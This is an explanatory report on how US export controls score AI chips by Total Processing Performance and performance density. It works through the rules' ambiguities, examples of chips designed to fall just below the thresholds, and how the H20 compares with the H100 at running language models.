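The main fix was to count only MACs. The 2022 notes covered almost any operation, including bitwise ones, but under the 2023 notes comparisons, bitwise operations and lone additions don't count toward the score. BIS also dropped the special rules for artificial neurons built in hardware and for analog units. The entry now covers chips with at least one digital processing unit, and the notes give no method for scoring analog units. This could matter for in-memory processors, which the entry lists as an example of a controlled chip type, because some do their arithmetic in analog circuits.

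The 2 converts MacTOPS to the rate on a datasheet. The note says only that 2 × MacTOPS "may correspond" to that rate, sensibly, because not every manufacturer counts a MAC as two operations. If a datasheet advertises 300 trillion MACs per second at 8 bits, the exporter has to double the rate before multiplying by 8, which gives a TPP of 4,800 rather than 2,400.

The notes keep the 2022 rule's example of two ways to reach 4,800, now with the MACs written out:

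- 600 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits: 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800
- 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits: 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800

Entry 3A991.p, which covers less sensitive chips in the same part of the control list, doesn't weight performance by bit length. It uses 2 × MacTOPS and starts at 8 TOPS. A chip that does 8 TOPS at 4 bits and one that does 8 TFLOPS at 16 bits both reach that limit, although their TPPs are 32 and 128 respectively.

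### Peak rates and manufacturers' claims

Under Note 2, exporters must calculate MacTOPS at "its maximum value theoretically possible", which is assumed to be the highest value the manufacturer claims "in annual or brochure". "Annual" is presumably a misprint for "manual".

The theoretical maximum and the claimed value can differ. The version of Nvidia's H100 for large servers, called the SXM, has 528 tensor cores, and each can do 512 MACs per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's advertised rate assumes a clock speed of 1.83 GHz:

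- MACs per second: 528 × 512 × 1.83 billion = 494.7 trillion
- TPP: 2 × 494.7 × 16 = about 15,830

Nvidia's figures for some other kinds of arithmetic, however, are based on the same chip running at 1.98 GHz. At that speed the tensor cores would score about 17,130, or 8% more. The note doesn't mention clock speeds, but its assumption about brochures favours the lower figure, and an exporter who uses that figure can at least cite a document. The choice makes no difference for the H100, whose score is far above 4,800 either way, but it could matter for a chip just under a limit.

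Manufacturers normally want to print the largest number they can defend, but relying on brochures also gives a company whose chip is close to a limit a reason to print a smaller one. The words "theoretically possible" presumably guard against this, because a figure below what the hardware can do isn't the maximum. Someone still has to know what the hardware can do, and foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs, can't easily find out. According to CSET, they lack the technology to screen a customer's design files for TPP, so they mostly depend on the customer's own figures.

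The 2023 rule created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which allows exports of certain less sensitive chips, in some cases only after the exporter has notified the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023), BIS asks exporters to put the chip's TPP in the notification and attach a datasheet or similar document. Under its January 2026 policy for exports to China, BIS also requires a laboratory check of every shipment.

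Programmable chips are harder to score because the buyer configures their logic. The same chip might hold many small multipliers or fewer large ones, so its peak rate depends on a design the buyer hasn't made yet. The entry names these chips, but the notes don't specify which configuration to assume. An exporter would probably use the highest rate in the manufacturer's brochure, if there is one.

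### The H100 from its datasheet

Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 SXM lists most tensor-core rates with sparsity. Under Note 3, the TPP of a chip that can process both sparse and dense matrices is based on the dense rate, so the exporter has to halve those figures before calculating TPP.

| Tensor core format | Datasheet rate with sparsity (trillions per second) | Dense rate | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
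| FP64 | none | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |
| TF32 | 989 | 494.5 | 32 | 15,824 |
| FP16 and BF16 | 1,979 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| FP8 | 3,958 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| INT8 | 3,958 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |

Apart from rounding, every format gives the H100 the same score except FP64, which gives a lower one. Under Note 2, the highest score counts when formats give different results, so the H100's TPP is about 15,830.

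An exporter who forgot to halve the sparse rates would get about 31,660. Those rates include multiplications by zero that the chip never carries out, so excluding them fits both Note 3 and the definition of MacTOPS. Note 3 doesn't literally cover a chip that can process only sparse matrices, which has no dense rate. For such a chip, an exporter could reasonably rely on the definition of MacTOPS and count only the multiplications the chip performs.

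### Which bits count

The bit length of the operation is "the largest bit-length of the inputs to the multiply operation". BIS has published little to help exporters apply this phrase. In its December 2023 FAQs, the section on the revised parameters covers only die area. For an unusual number format, exporters can consult the text of the note or ask BIS for a ruling.

The bit length of a wide accumulator doesn't count, because the running total it holds is not an input to the multiplication. This settles the ambiguity in the 2022 definition, which also counted outputs.

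A wide accumulator can still slow a chip down, in which case the highest-result rule determines which speed counts. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, does about 330 TFLOPS on 16-bit inputs with a 16-bit accumulator but only about 165 with a 32-bit accumulator. These rates give TPPs of about 5,285 and 2,640. Training usually needs the more precise accumulator, so the slower rate may better reflect what the card can do in training, but the faster rate sets its TPP and puts it above 4,800.

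**Mixed inputs.** When the inputs to a multiplication differ in length, TPP uses the length of the longest. Many companies store a language model's weights in 4 bits and keep the activations, the values passing between layers, in 16. The bit length is then 16. This rule rarely matters on most current chips, because software expands each weight to 16 bits before the multiplication. It would matter for a chip with multipliers that take one 4-bit and one 16-bit number. If its maker advertised 600 TOPS "with 4-bit weights", an exporter might calculate 600 × 4 = 2,400, but the correct TPP is 600 × 16 = 9,600.

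This is a harsh result for such a chip. Multiplying a 4-bit integer by a 16-bit one combines 4 × 16 = 64 pairs of bits, the same as multiplying two 8-bit integers. The two multipliers need roughly similar amounts of circuitry, yet at equal speed the mixed one scores twice as high. Still, using the larger input's bit length is simple, and a designer can't lower the score by shrinking only one of the two inputs.

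The note doesn't specify whether a TF32 "input" is the 32-bit number that the program supplies or the 19 bits of it that reach the multiplier. The choice doesn't affect the A100's or the H100's score, because other formats score at least as high.

The ambiguity would matter for a chip that ran TF32 more than half as fast as FP16. Such a chip is plausible, since both formats have ten mantissa bits and need similar multipliers, although TF32 needs twice as much input data. A chip that did 200 TFLOPS in either format would score 3,200 at FP16. At TF32 it would score 3,800 if the bit length is 19 and 6,400 if it is 32, so the choice of bit length would determine whether the chip was above or below 4,800. The words "inputs to the multiply operation" slightly favour 19, but a cautious exporter would use 32.

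**Shared scale factors.** With its shared scales, the MX version of FP4 takes up 4.25 bits per number. Nvidia's NVFP4, which uses blocks of 16 instead of 32, takes up 4.5. The chip multiplies the 4-bit numbers with each other and applies the scales once per block, so the natural bit length is 4. The note doesn't mention scales, though, and someone could argue that the scale is part of the input. For a chip that does 1,150 TOPS in one of these formats, the possible results are:

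- 4 bits: 1,150 × 4 = 4,600
- 4.25 bits: 1,150 × 4.25 = 4,888
- 4.5 bits: 1,150 × 4.5 = 5,175

The argument for a bit length of 4 is much stronger here than the argument for 19 with TF32, because a whole block shares the scale and the hardware can leave it out of the individual multiplications.

**Weights that need no multiplier.** Some experimental language models restrict every weight to −1, 0 or 1. A chip designed for them could add the input, subtract it or skip it, without a multiplier. The result is still A × B + C, so mathematically the operation is a MAC, and with 8-bit activations its bit length would be 8. A designer could argue that the chip performs no "multiply operation" and so has no MacTOPS. That would give a potentially very fast AI chip a TPP of zero, which BIS can't have intended, but the notes define the computation only by its formula and don't address hardware that computes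 the same result another way.

### Adding up processing units

Note 1 ends by telling exporters to add the TPPs of all the processing units on the chip:

TPP = TPP₁ + TPP₂ + … + TPPₙ

When a chip's processing units are identical, adding their individual scores gives the same TPP as using the chip's total rate. The H100's 528 tensor cores score about 30 each and 15,830 together, which matches the score calculated from the datasheet rate. Unlike Composite Theoretical Performance, which counted secondary units at 75% if they shared memory, TPP counts every unit in full.

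How to count units of different kinds is less clear. The H100 has vector units as well as tensor cores, and these can also do MACs. Their 67 TFLOPS at 32 bits gives a TPP of 2,144. Adding that to the tensor cores' score would raise the chip's total to about 17,980. The effect is larger on the A100 because its vector units do 78 TFLOPS at 16 bits. They would add 1,248 to the tensor cores' 4,992, an increase of 25%.

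Read literally, Note 1 requires adding the vector units' performance to the matrix units', since it covers "all processing units" with no exception for vector units. The usual practice seems to be to leave vector units out. CSET describes the calculation as finding the chip's dense performance at every bit length and taking the highest value, with no step for combining matrix and vector units. The datasheets that Note 2 points exporters to also list the two rates separately. Leaving vector units out also makes physical sense, because the two kinds of unit share data paths and a power budget and may not be able to reach their peaks together. But the notes don't define a processing unit or address whether units can run at the same time.

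The order of the steps can also change the score. Suppose one unit on a chip handles only FP16, at 150 TFLOPS, and another handles only INT8, at 300 TOPS. Each scores 2,400. If the exporter scores each unit and then adds the scores, as Note 1 describes, the total is 4,800 and the chip is in the upper class. If the exporter first compares the formats across the whole chip, as the last sentence of Note 2 could suggest, the highest result is 2,400. The first reading fits the words better, and is also fairer if both units can work at once. A company that used the second reading without a ruling from BIS would be taking a considerable risk.

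### Dies, packages and boards

TPP applies to an "integrated circuit", which could mean a bare die, a finished package or something larger. CSET points out that each die in a multi-die package scores less than the whole package. Biren's BR100, for example, has two dies and scores 16,384, or 8,192 per die.

The score of a single die can instead go down, because manufacturers often disable parts of a chip during testing and packaging. The full H100 die has 144 processor blocks. Nvidia enables 132 of them in the SXM version and 114 in a version that plugs into an ordinary server slot. The 114-block version has a TPP of about 12,100. With all 144 blocks running at the SXM's speed, the die would score about 17,270. A foundry may therefore ship bare dies with a higher potential score than any product its customer intends to sell.

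CSET says that exporters should calculate TPP at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board. Two separately packaged chips that score 2,500 each would count as 5,000 if they were on the same board. CSET bases this on the Export Administration Regulations' broad definition of an integrated circuit, which it says includes several packages bonded to a common circuit board. The evident purpose is to stop companies from dividing one controlled chip into several uncontrolled ones and selling them side by side.

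Statements by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fit this reading less well. In answering a comment on the 2022 rule, BIS wrote that 3A090 and the matching computer entry, 4A090, control items based on "the performance of a single chip". It contrasted this with Adjusted Peak Performance, which covers many chips together. The FAQs similarly describe 4A090 as covering computers and electronic assemblies that contain integrated circuits, "any of which" meets the limits. A board carrying eight chips that score 1,000 each would have a TPP of 8,000 by CSET's method, but if each chip counts separately, none comes near a limit.

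The two positions are compatible if "chip" has the broad meaning that CSET describes. Even then, the line between one integrated circuit and several is hard to draw. Large AI servers often carry eight accelerator modules that plug into one board through connectors. The shared board is a reason to add up the modules' TPP, but they aren't bonded to it, which is a reason to count them separately. The choice doesn't matter for H100 modules, because each is well above 4,800 by itself, but it could determine whether a server built from weaker chips needs a licence.

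The Export Administration Regulations, as they stood in August 2026, require licence applicants to state an aggregate TPP for each item they export, which is the sum of the TPPs of its integrated circuits. For a server with eight H100s, the aggregate is about 126,700. Officials can see from this figure how much computing power is leaving the country, but the item's classification still depends on the TPP of the individual integrated circuits.

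### The notes in force in late 2026

BIS has changed the rules around the definition several times, apparently without changing the definition itself. It issued corrections to the 2023 rule in April 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction published that February, reprinted the full entry, with the formula, the definition of MacTOPS and the explanation of the 2 in the same words as in 2023. The old Technical Note 1 now came under the heading "Technical Note 2 to 3A090.a and 3A090.b", because a new note on estimating a die's transistor count had been added before it.

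The January 2026 rule on exports to China changed how officials review applications but did not change the control list. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved a deadline in the entry's note on foundries. The regulations in force that August still referred licence applicants to the technical notes for the method of calculating TPP.

The 2023 definition of TPP is very probably still in force, although the November 2026 rule amended the control list. In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes new restrictions on data centres and destinations, tighter checks on chips from foundries and the repeal of an earlier licensing scheme, but no change to the formula. Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's changes doesn't include one either. The controls now depend on the definition more heavily than before, because the rule's limit for data centres applies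 to the combined TPP of many chips.

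## How performance density works alongside TPP

TPP rates one chip at a time, so a buyer could get around a TPP limit by using more chips. Four chips that score 4,000 each can do as much arithmetic as one that scores 16,000. The October 2023 rule therefore added performance density, a chip's TPP divided by the area of its logic dies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to stop companies from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" to match a restricted one.

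Performance density is useful alongside TPP because it stays the same when a chip is split into smaller ones. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,830 on a die of 814 mm², so its density is 19.4. If Nvidia divided the same circuits equally among four chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is below the 4,800 threshold. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4.

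The same reasoning applies to a whole silicon wafer. A&O Shearman's *U.S. Clarifies and Strengthens Restrictions on Semiconductor Exports to China* (2023), written after a public briefing by BIS, notes that a wafer has limited space, so the performance density of its chips determines how much computing power it can supply. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². Ignoring waste at the edges, its chips would have a combined TPP of about 1.37 million at the H100's density and about 226,000 at 3.2, one of the rule's limits.

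Density also helps separate new chips from old ones. According to CSET, officials probably wanted to lower the TPP limit to 1,600 for data-centre chips, but that limit alone would also have covered discontinued products and gaming chips. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has a TPP of 2,000 on an 815 mm² die, for a density of 2.5. The L4, from 2023, has a slightly lower TPP of about 1,940, but its die is only 294 mm², so its density is 6.6. The 2023 rule requires a licence to send an L4 to China but leaves the V100 outside entry 3A090.

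### Applicable die area

The area used in the calculation, called the applicable die area, is that of all the chip's non-planar logic dies, in square millimetres. It covers the whole of each die, including parts that do no arithmetic. In its December 2023 FAQs, the Bureau of Industry and Security answered several questions about what to include:

- Cache, the fast memory built into a logic die, counts.
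- Separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory don't count, because they are memory and not logic.
- If a package combines several small dies (chiplets), only those with non-planar transistors count.
- If a manufacturer stacks logic dies on top of one another, the area of every level counts.

Suppose a package contains two stacked 400 mm² non-planar logic dies, a 200 mm² planar die for input and output, and six memory stacks. Its applicable die area is 800 mm², although the logic stack covers only 400 mm² of the package. With a TPP of 2,400, its performance density would be 3.

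These answers don't settle how to treat a separate die that contains only cache, such as those AMD stacks on some of its processors. The die is memory, which is the reason BIS gave for excluding high-bandwidth memory, but foundries make it with the same kind of process as a logic die. A designer who wanted a lower performance density would argue that its area counts.

### The 2023 thresholds

A chip belongs in entry 3A090 if it meets both conditions in any row of this table.

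| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a (upper) | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a (upper) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b (lower) | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b (lower) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A TPP of 4,800 or more is enough by itself to subject a chip to the controls, so a slow interconnect no longer exempts it. Performance density matters only for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800.

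The last row has no upper limit on TPP, so a chip with a TPP of 5,000 and a density of 4 fits both classes. This overlap makes little practical difference for a data-centre chip, because the licence exception for the lower class excludes any data-centre chip that meets the limits of the upper class.

These thresholds are probably still in force. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* lists the same values in the entry after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) corrected it in February 2025, and May guidance from BIS (2026) still referred to both classes. BIS mentions no change to the thresholds in its summary of the November 2026 rule.

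### Gaming chips and the data-centre test

The density limits apply only to chips that a company designs or markets for data centres. Other chips are outside 3A090 if their TPP is below 4,800, however dense they are. BIS added this exemption so that the entry would not cover more and more consumer chips as they improved.

According to CSET, officials and lawyers look at a chip's features and advertising to decide whether it is for data centres. A socket for high-bandwidth connections would be evidence that it is, and so would a press release or datasheet that promotes it for data centres.

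Two products with the same type of die can therefore be treated very differently. Nvidia also uses the L4's die in a gaming card, the RTX 4070 Ti, where it runs faster and has a TPP of about 2,570 and a density of 8.7. The gaming card is outside the entry, while the slower L4 is in the upper class. The L4 is easier to install in large numbers because it is a small, low-power card made for servers, but the arithmetic circuits are the same.

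A non-data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in the upper class, but it qualifies for the licence exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). Data-centre chips in the lower class also qualify. For a shipment to China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau, the exporter must have a written purchase order and notify BIS, which has 25 calendar days to allow the export or require a licence application. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, for example, needs this notification.

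Meeting the technical limits doesn't guarantee approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it also considers the quantity, the customer and the intended use, so it declined to publish a list of eligible chips. Each notification covers one end user, and an approval is valid only for the exporter who applied. The exception doesn't cover military customers or uses.

The exporter must state the chip's performance density. A reseller that does not know it can authorise BIS to ask the manufacturer, though BIS expects to have the figure already in most cases.

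The rule at first used the same exception for exports to less restricted countries, but did not require notification for them. BIS (2024) moved these exports in April 2024 to a separate exception called Advanced Computing Authorized, which covers the same chips, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* explains.

### How large an uncontrolled chip must be

A data-centre chip with a TPP from 1,600 to just below 2,400 is outside both classes only if its density is below 3.2. From 2,400 to just below 4,800, its density must be below 1.6. Each limit implies a minimum area:

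- TPP from 1,600 to below 2,400: area > TPP ÷ 3.2
- TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800: area > TPP ÷ 1.6

The table also shows the area needed to stay out of the upper class, which is TPP ÷ 5.92.

| TPP | Area to avoid the upper class | Area to avoid both classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | over 270 mm² | over 500 mm² |
| 2,000 | over 338 mm² | over 625 mm² |
| 2,399 | over 405 mm² | about 750 mm² |
| 2,400 | over 405 mm² | over 1,500 mm² |
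| 3,600 | over 608 mm² | over 2,250 mm² |
| 4,799 | about 811 mm² | about 3,000 mm² |
| 4,800 | impossible | impossible |

The jump at 2,400 matters most, because one extra point of TPP doubles the die area a chip needs to stay uncontrolled. Lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern on the wafer, cover at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 mm², in one exposure. A die of that size with a TPP of 2,399 has a performance density of 2.8 and stays uncontrolled. At a TPP of 2,400, it would need over 1,500 mm². An uncontrolled data-centre chip with a single ordinary die therefore can't reach a TPP of 2,400.

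The cap could fall as manufacturers adopt the newest lithography machines, known as High-NA, which expose only half the area (429 mm²). A die of that size with a TPP of 1,600 would have a density of 3.7, so its designer would have to keep its TPP below 1,600 to avoid control.

A designer can exceed a TPP of 2,400 by putting several dies in one package, but the gain is small at first. Two 800 mm² dies, with a total area of 1,600 mm², allow a TPP of up to about 2,560. That is 7% more than one such die could have alone, with twice the silicon. Getting close to 4,800 takes about 3,000 mm², or four very large dies.

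Combining chips on a circuit board has a similar effect if exporters follow CSET's advice to calculate both measures for the whole board. Two uncontrolled chips, each with a TPP of 2,399 and an area of 800 mm², would have a combined TPP of 4,798. Their performance density would still be 3, but at that density the higher TPP puts the board in the lower class.

### Bit weighting in the density score

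TPP is the top half of the density formula, so density weights operations by bit length too. Each density limit allows twice as many operations per square millimetre when the bit length halves:

| Density limit | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second per mm² | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5.92 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 1.48 |

The format with the highest TPP also sets the density, since the chip's area is the same for every format. Suppose a 700 mm² data-centre chip does 130 TFLOPS at 16 bits and 260 at 8 bits. Its TPP is 2,080 and its density is 2.97, so it is uncontrolled. If the designer added a 4-bit mode at 580 TFLOPS without changing the 16-bit and 8-bit speeds, the TPP would rise to 2,320 and the density to 3.31, which would put the chip in the lower class.

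Any error in the bit weighting therefore affects both tests. For example, if 4-bit operations should count less than a quarter as much as 16-bit ones, the rule overstates both this chip's TPP and its performance density.

### Small chips and padded dies

The density threshold has no effect on chips with a TPP below 1,600, although BIS said in its press release that the threshold would "preempt future workarounds". If Nvidia divided the H100's circuits among ten chips instead of four, each would have a TPP of 1,583 and an area of about 81 mm². All ten would be uncontrolled despite their density of 19.4, and together they would use no more logic silicon than one H100.

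That would be an awkward way to build an AI system, because data that used to move within one die would have to travel between ten, over slower links that use more power. Under CSET's reading, mounting all ten on one board would also bring them back under control. The 1,600 floor therefore makes the workaround much less attractive, though it doesn't prevent it.

Above a TPP of 1,600, a designer can lower a chip's density by making it bigger. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,300 on 600 mm² has a density of 3.8 and is in the lower class. Adding 120 mm² of cache reduces its density to 3.19, so it is uncontrolled. Its peak arithmetic speed is the same, and it may run real programs faster because the larger cache means it waits for data from memory less often.

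A chipmaker can also lower a chip's TPP and density by permanently disabling part of it. An H100 with only 20 of its 132 active processor blocks left working would have a TPP of about 2,398 and a density of 2.9, just outside both classes. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China after the rule, has similar scores.

The definition also treats all non-planar silicon alike. A designer could pair a 400 mm² die from an expensive 4-nanometre process with a 350 mm² die from a much cheaper 16-nanometre one. If the first die did all the arithmetic and the TPP was 2,300, the performance density would be 5.75 using that die's area alone, but 3.07 using the area of both. BIS presumably excluded planar dies to stop designers from adding area with even cheaper silicon, though it didn't explain the choice.

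Planar dies are excluded from the applicable area, but their arithmetic still counts towards TPP. Moving some of a chip's arithmetic to a planar die would therefore raise its performance density, while a chip with only planar dies has an applicable area of zero and no density at all. Google's first AI chip, from 2015, was a 28-nanometre planar design that did 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 736. Six such dies in one package would have a TPP of 4,416 and apparently be uncontrolled. The gap is small in practice, since planar transistors are slower and use more power.

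*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes that the control criteria exclude the size and bandwidth of off-chip memory. A designer can therefore speed up a language model's answers by adding faster memory stacks to an uncontrolled chip, without changing its TPP or performance density.

### What padding costs

The usual reply to these objections is that large dies are expensive, because fewer fit on a wafer and each is more likely to contain a manufacturing defect. To estimate the effect roughly, suppose a finished wafer costs $17,000 and has an average of one defect per 10 cm², and that any defect ruins a die.

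| Die area | Dies per wafer | Share without defects | Cost per good die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mm² | about 143 | 67% | about $180 |
| 750 mm² | about 70 | 47% | about $515 |

The larger die costs nearly three times as much. But if the extra 350 mm² is idle, defects there do no harm, and the cost falls to about $360. Either way, padding adds a few hundred dollars to a product that may sell for thousands, so the die cost alone probably won't deter a company with eager customers.

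Wafer space is a bigger obstacle. Matching one H100's peak arithmetic takes seven chips with a TPP of 2,399. At about 750 mm² each, together they use more than six times as much silicon as the H100. The buyer also has to pay for seven sets of memory, more servers and more links. Padding doesn't remove this burden, because it only lets a single-die chip's TPP rise from just below 1,600 to just below 2,400.

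The density test limits fairly well how much arithmetic a buyer can get from large uncontrolled chips. But it is a poor measure of how advanced any one of those chips is, because a modern die with most of its circuits switched off can have the same density as a V100.

### Where 5.92, 3.2 and 1.6 come from

BIS doesn't appear to have published a reason for any of the three density limits. At 16 bits, the two lower ones correspond to 0.1 and 0.2 TFLOPS per square millimetre, and the TPP limits of 1,600, 2,400 and 4,800 correspond to 100, 150 and 300 TFLOPS. Whoever chose these limits probably started with round 16-bit figures and multiplied by 16.

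The remaining limit, 5.92, is 0.37 multiplied by 16. Nvidia's A100 does 312 TFLOPS at 16 bits on an 826 mm² die, or 0.378 TFLOPS per square millimetre, which truncates to 0.37. BIS may have taken the limit from the A100, which also scores just above the 4,800 TPP threshold. This is only a guess from the arithmetic, but it would explain why the limit isn't a round number such as 6.

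## Chips designed to fit the 2023 limits

Within weeks of the October 2023 rule, details emerged of three new Nvidia data-centre chips for China: the H20, the L20 and the L2. A gaming card, the RTX 4090 D, followed in December. Each scores just below a limit in entry 3A090, but the limit is not the same for all four.

| Chip | Dense 16-bit rate (TFLOPS) | TPP | Die area | Performance density | Limit just above it |
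|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.91 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 119.5 | 1,912 | 609 mm² | 3.14 | density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 96.5 | 1,544 | 294 mm² | 5.25 | TPP of 1,600 |
| RTX 4090 D | 294.2 | 4,707 | 609 mm² | 7.7 | TPP of 4,800 |

The H20 has the same large die as the H100, but that die is smaller than the 1,500 mm² of silicon that a chip with a TPP of 2,400 must exceed to stay uncontrolled. Nvidia therefore kept the H20's TPP 1.3% below 2,400.

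The L20's die is smaller, so the chip reaches the density limit first. At 609 mm², a density of 3.2 corresponds to a TPP of about 1,950. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more would need a die of over 500 mm² to stay uncontrolled, and the L2 has the same small die as the L4. Nvidia therefore made the L2 about 20% slower than the L4, which brought its TPP below 1,600, where the density limit doesn't apply.

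The RTX 4090 D is a gaming card, so only the 4,800 limit applies. Nvidia advertises 1,177 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. Halving that to remove the sparsity speedup, then multiplying by the bit length of 8, gives a score of about 4,708, compared with about 5,285 for the ordinary RTX 4090. Nvidia lowered the score by enabling 11% fewer cores.

Nvidia limited the H20's performance partly by switching off cores. Software running on the chip detects 78 active processor blocks, compared with 132 on the H100. At the H100's speed per block, those 78 would do about 585 TFLOPS, so Nvidia must also have slowed the tensor cores in each block to about a quarter of their normal rate.

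The technical notes leave unclear whether exporters must add the scores of vector and matrix units, but BIS evidently accepts that vector units don't count. The H20's vector units do 44 TFLOPS at 32 bits, for a score of 1,408. Adding that to the matrix units' score would raise the chip's TPP to 3,776 and its density to 4.6, which would put it in the lower class. The same method would put the L20 and L2 in the upper class. Yet Nvidia sold the H20 in China without a licence for more than a year, and officials created a separate requirement when they decided to stop the sales.

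### AMD, Intel and the Chinese designers

Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that US officials had found AMD's first chip for China, the MI309, too powerful to sell without a licence. AMD then sold the MI308 instead, a slower version of its MI300X.

AMD could reach a higher TPP than Nvidia under the density limit because the MI300X has more die area. It stacks eight arithmetic dies on four larger ones for cache and connections, for a total of roughly 2,400 mm². All of the dies have non-planar transistors, so all of that area counts in the density calculation. A chip with that area can have a TPP of up to about 3,840 before its density reaches 1.6. AMD doesn't appear to have published a full datasheet for the MI308, so it's unclear how close that chip comes to the limit.

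Intel listed two China versions of its Gaudi 3 chip, the HL-328 and HL-388, in an April 2024 white paper. Both kept the standard chip's 128 GB of memory and 3.7 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Their power limit was 450 watts, half that of the fastest standard version, which suggests that Intel had greatly reduced their arithmetic performance.

Chinese designers who relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC faced the same limits. The AI chip companies MetaX and Enflame submitted modified designs to TSMC to keep their access to it, according to Abachy's *Chinese AI chip firms navigate US sanctions adjusted designs*. Reuters reported in June 2024 that they did this in late 2023, and that MetaX created a downgraded chip, the C280, after its flagship C500 sold out in China. The reports don't include the rates and die areas needed to calculate a score for either new design.

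### What the H20 kept

Nvidia removed 85% of the H100's matrix arithmetic to make the H20, but gave the H20 more memory and faster access to it.

| | H20 | H100 SXM | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit rate | 148 TFLOPS | 989.5 TFLOPS | 15% |
| Dense 8-bit rate | 296 TFLOPS | 1,979 TFLOPS | 15% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 119% |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 120% |
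| Chip-to-chip link | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 100% |

Arithmetic usually limits how fast a language model reads a prompt, a phase called prefill, while memory bandwidth often limits how fast it writes the answer, which is called decoding. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia's research division, model the time that a decoding step takes as

time = max(operations ÷ peak arithmetic rate, bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) + waiting time

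The waiting time is spent on exchanges between chips. A TPP limit restricts only the arithmetic rate, so it has no effect on a step in which reading from memory takes longer than the arithmetic.

To generate one token for one user, a chip running a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter has to read all 70 GB of weights. An H20 can do that about 57 times per second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 is 19% faster at this. Processing a 10,000-token prompt takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, which is 4.7 seconds of peak arithmetic on the H20 and 0.7 seconds on the H100.

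SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars*, an analysis of the restrictions, forecast that no chip within the limits could run large transformers efficiently. The forecast was wrong, at least for decoding. SemiAnalysis later estimated that the H20 would be over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models.

However, that advantage shrinks as a chip serves more users, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. At 8 bits, the H20 beats the H100 only if the work needs fewer than about 88 operations per byte read. For 32 simultaneous users, Davies and colleagues put the work at about 42 operations per byte for Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, and about 90 for DeepSeek-V3. On these numbers, the H20 would keep its full 19% lead on Llama, and the two chips would be about level on DeepSeek-V3.

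The H100's lead is even larger in published measurements. In May 2025 the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, tested a DeepSeek model on H100s. Each eight-chip server processed about 52,300 prompt tokens per second and generated about 22,300 output tokens per second. Engineers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, reported in September 2025 that each of their H20 servers processed about 16,500 and generated about 5,700 with a model of the same design. Those rates are 32% of the H100's for processing prompts and 26% for generating output.

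The comparison is rough because Ant's prompts were twice as long and it used fewer chips. Both teams also served many users at once, which suits the H100. Still, these results make it hard to say that the H20 is better in general for generating text. It is better when few users share it or when each user needs fast answers.

The measured gap in prompt reading is also much smaller than the 6.7-to-1 gap in TPP. Counting two operations per active parameter, the H20 servers reached about half of their peak rate and the H100 servers about a quarter. Slower chips are often easier to run near their peak rate, so a ratio of peak rates can exaggerate the difference in useful work.

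### Training on the H20

According to *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), Tencent used H20s to train Hunyuan-Large, a language model it released in November 2024. The paper bases this on the model's published documentation. The training code is consistent with it, because the settings call for eight chips per server and a fast networking feature that Nvidia reserves for data-centre chips. *Whack-a-Chip* argues that better software makes hardware limits such as TPP futile.

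A company can train a strong model on H20s, but it needs nearly seven times as many chips or as much time as with H100s, which is the effect the TPP limit was supposed to have. Gupta and colleagues describe the H20 as having three-quarters of the H100's performance, but that can't refer to matrix arithmetic, because the H20 has only 15% of the H100's performance there. Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, which uses 52 billion parameters per token, on 7 trillion tokens, which took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. At half of their peak 16-bit rate, 10,000 H20s would need about 34 days for this training, and 10,000 H100s would need about five.

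### The 2025 licence requirement

By early 2025, much of the debate in Washington was about the computing used to run models. New reasoning models wrote thousands of tokens before answering, and companies were starting to use models as agents for long tasks. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argued that agents and automated AI research both need large amounts of this computing, and that more of it would speed up AI progress.

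*The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, counted over 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion, awaiting export to companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. 1.3 million H20s equal about 194,000 H100s in peak arithmetic and about 1.55 million in memory bandwidth.

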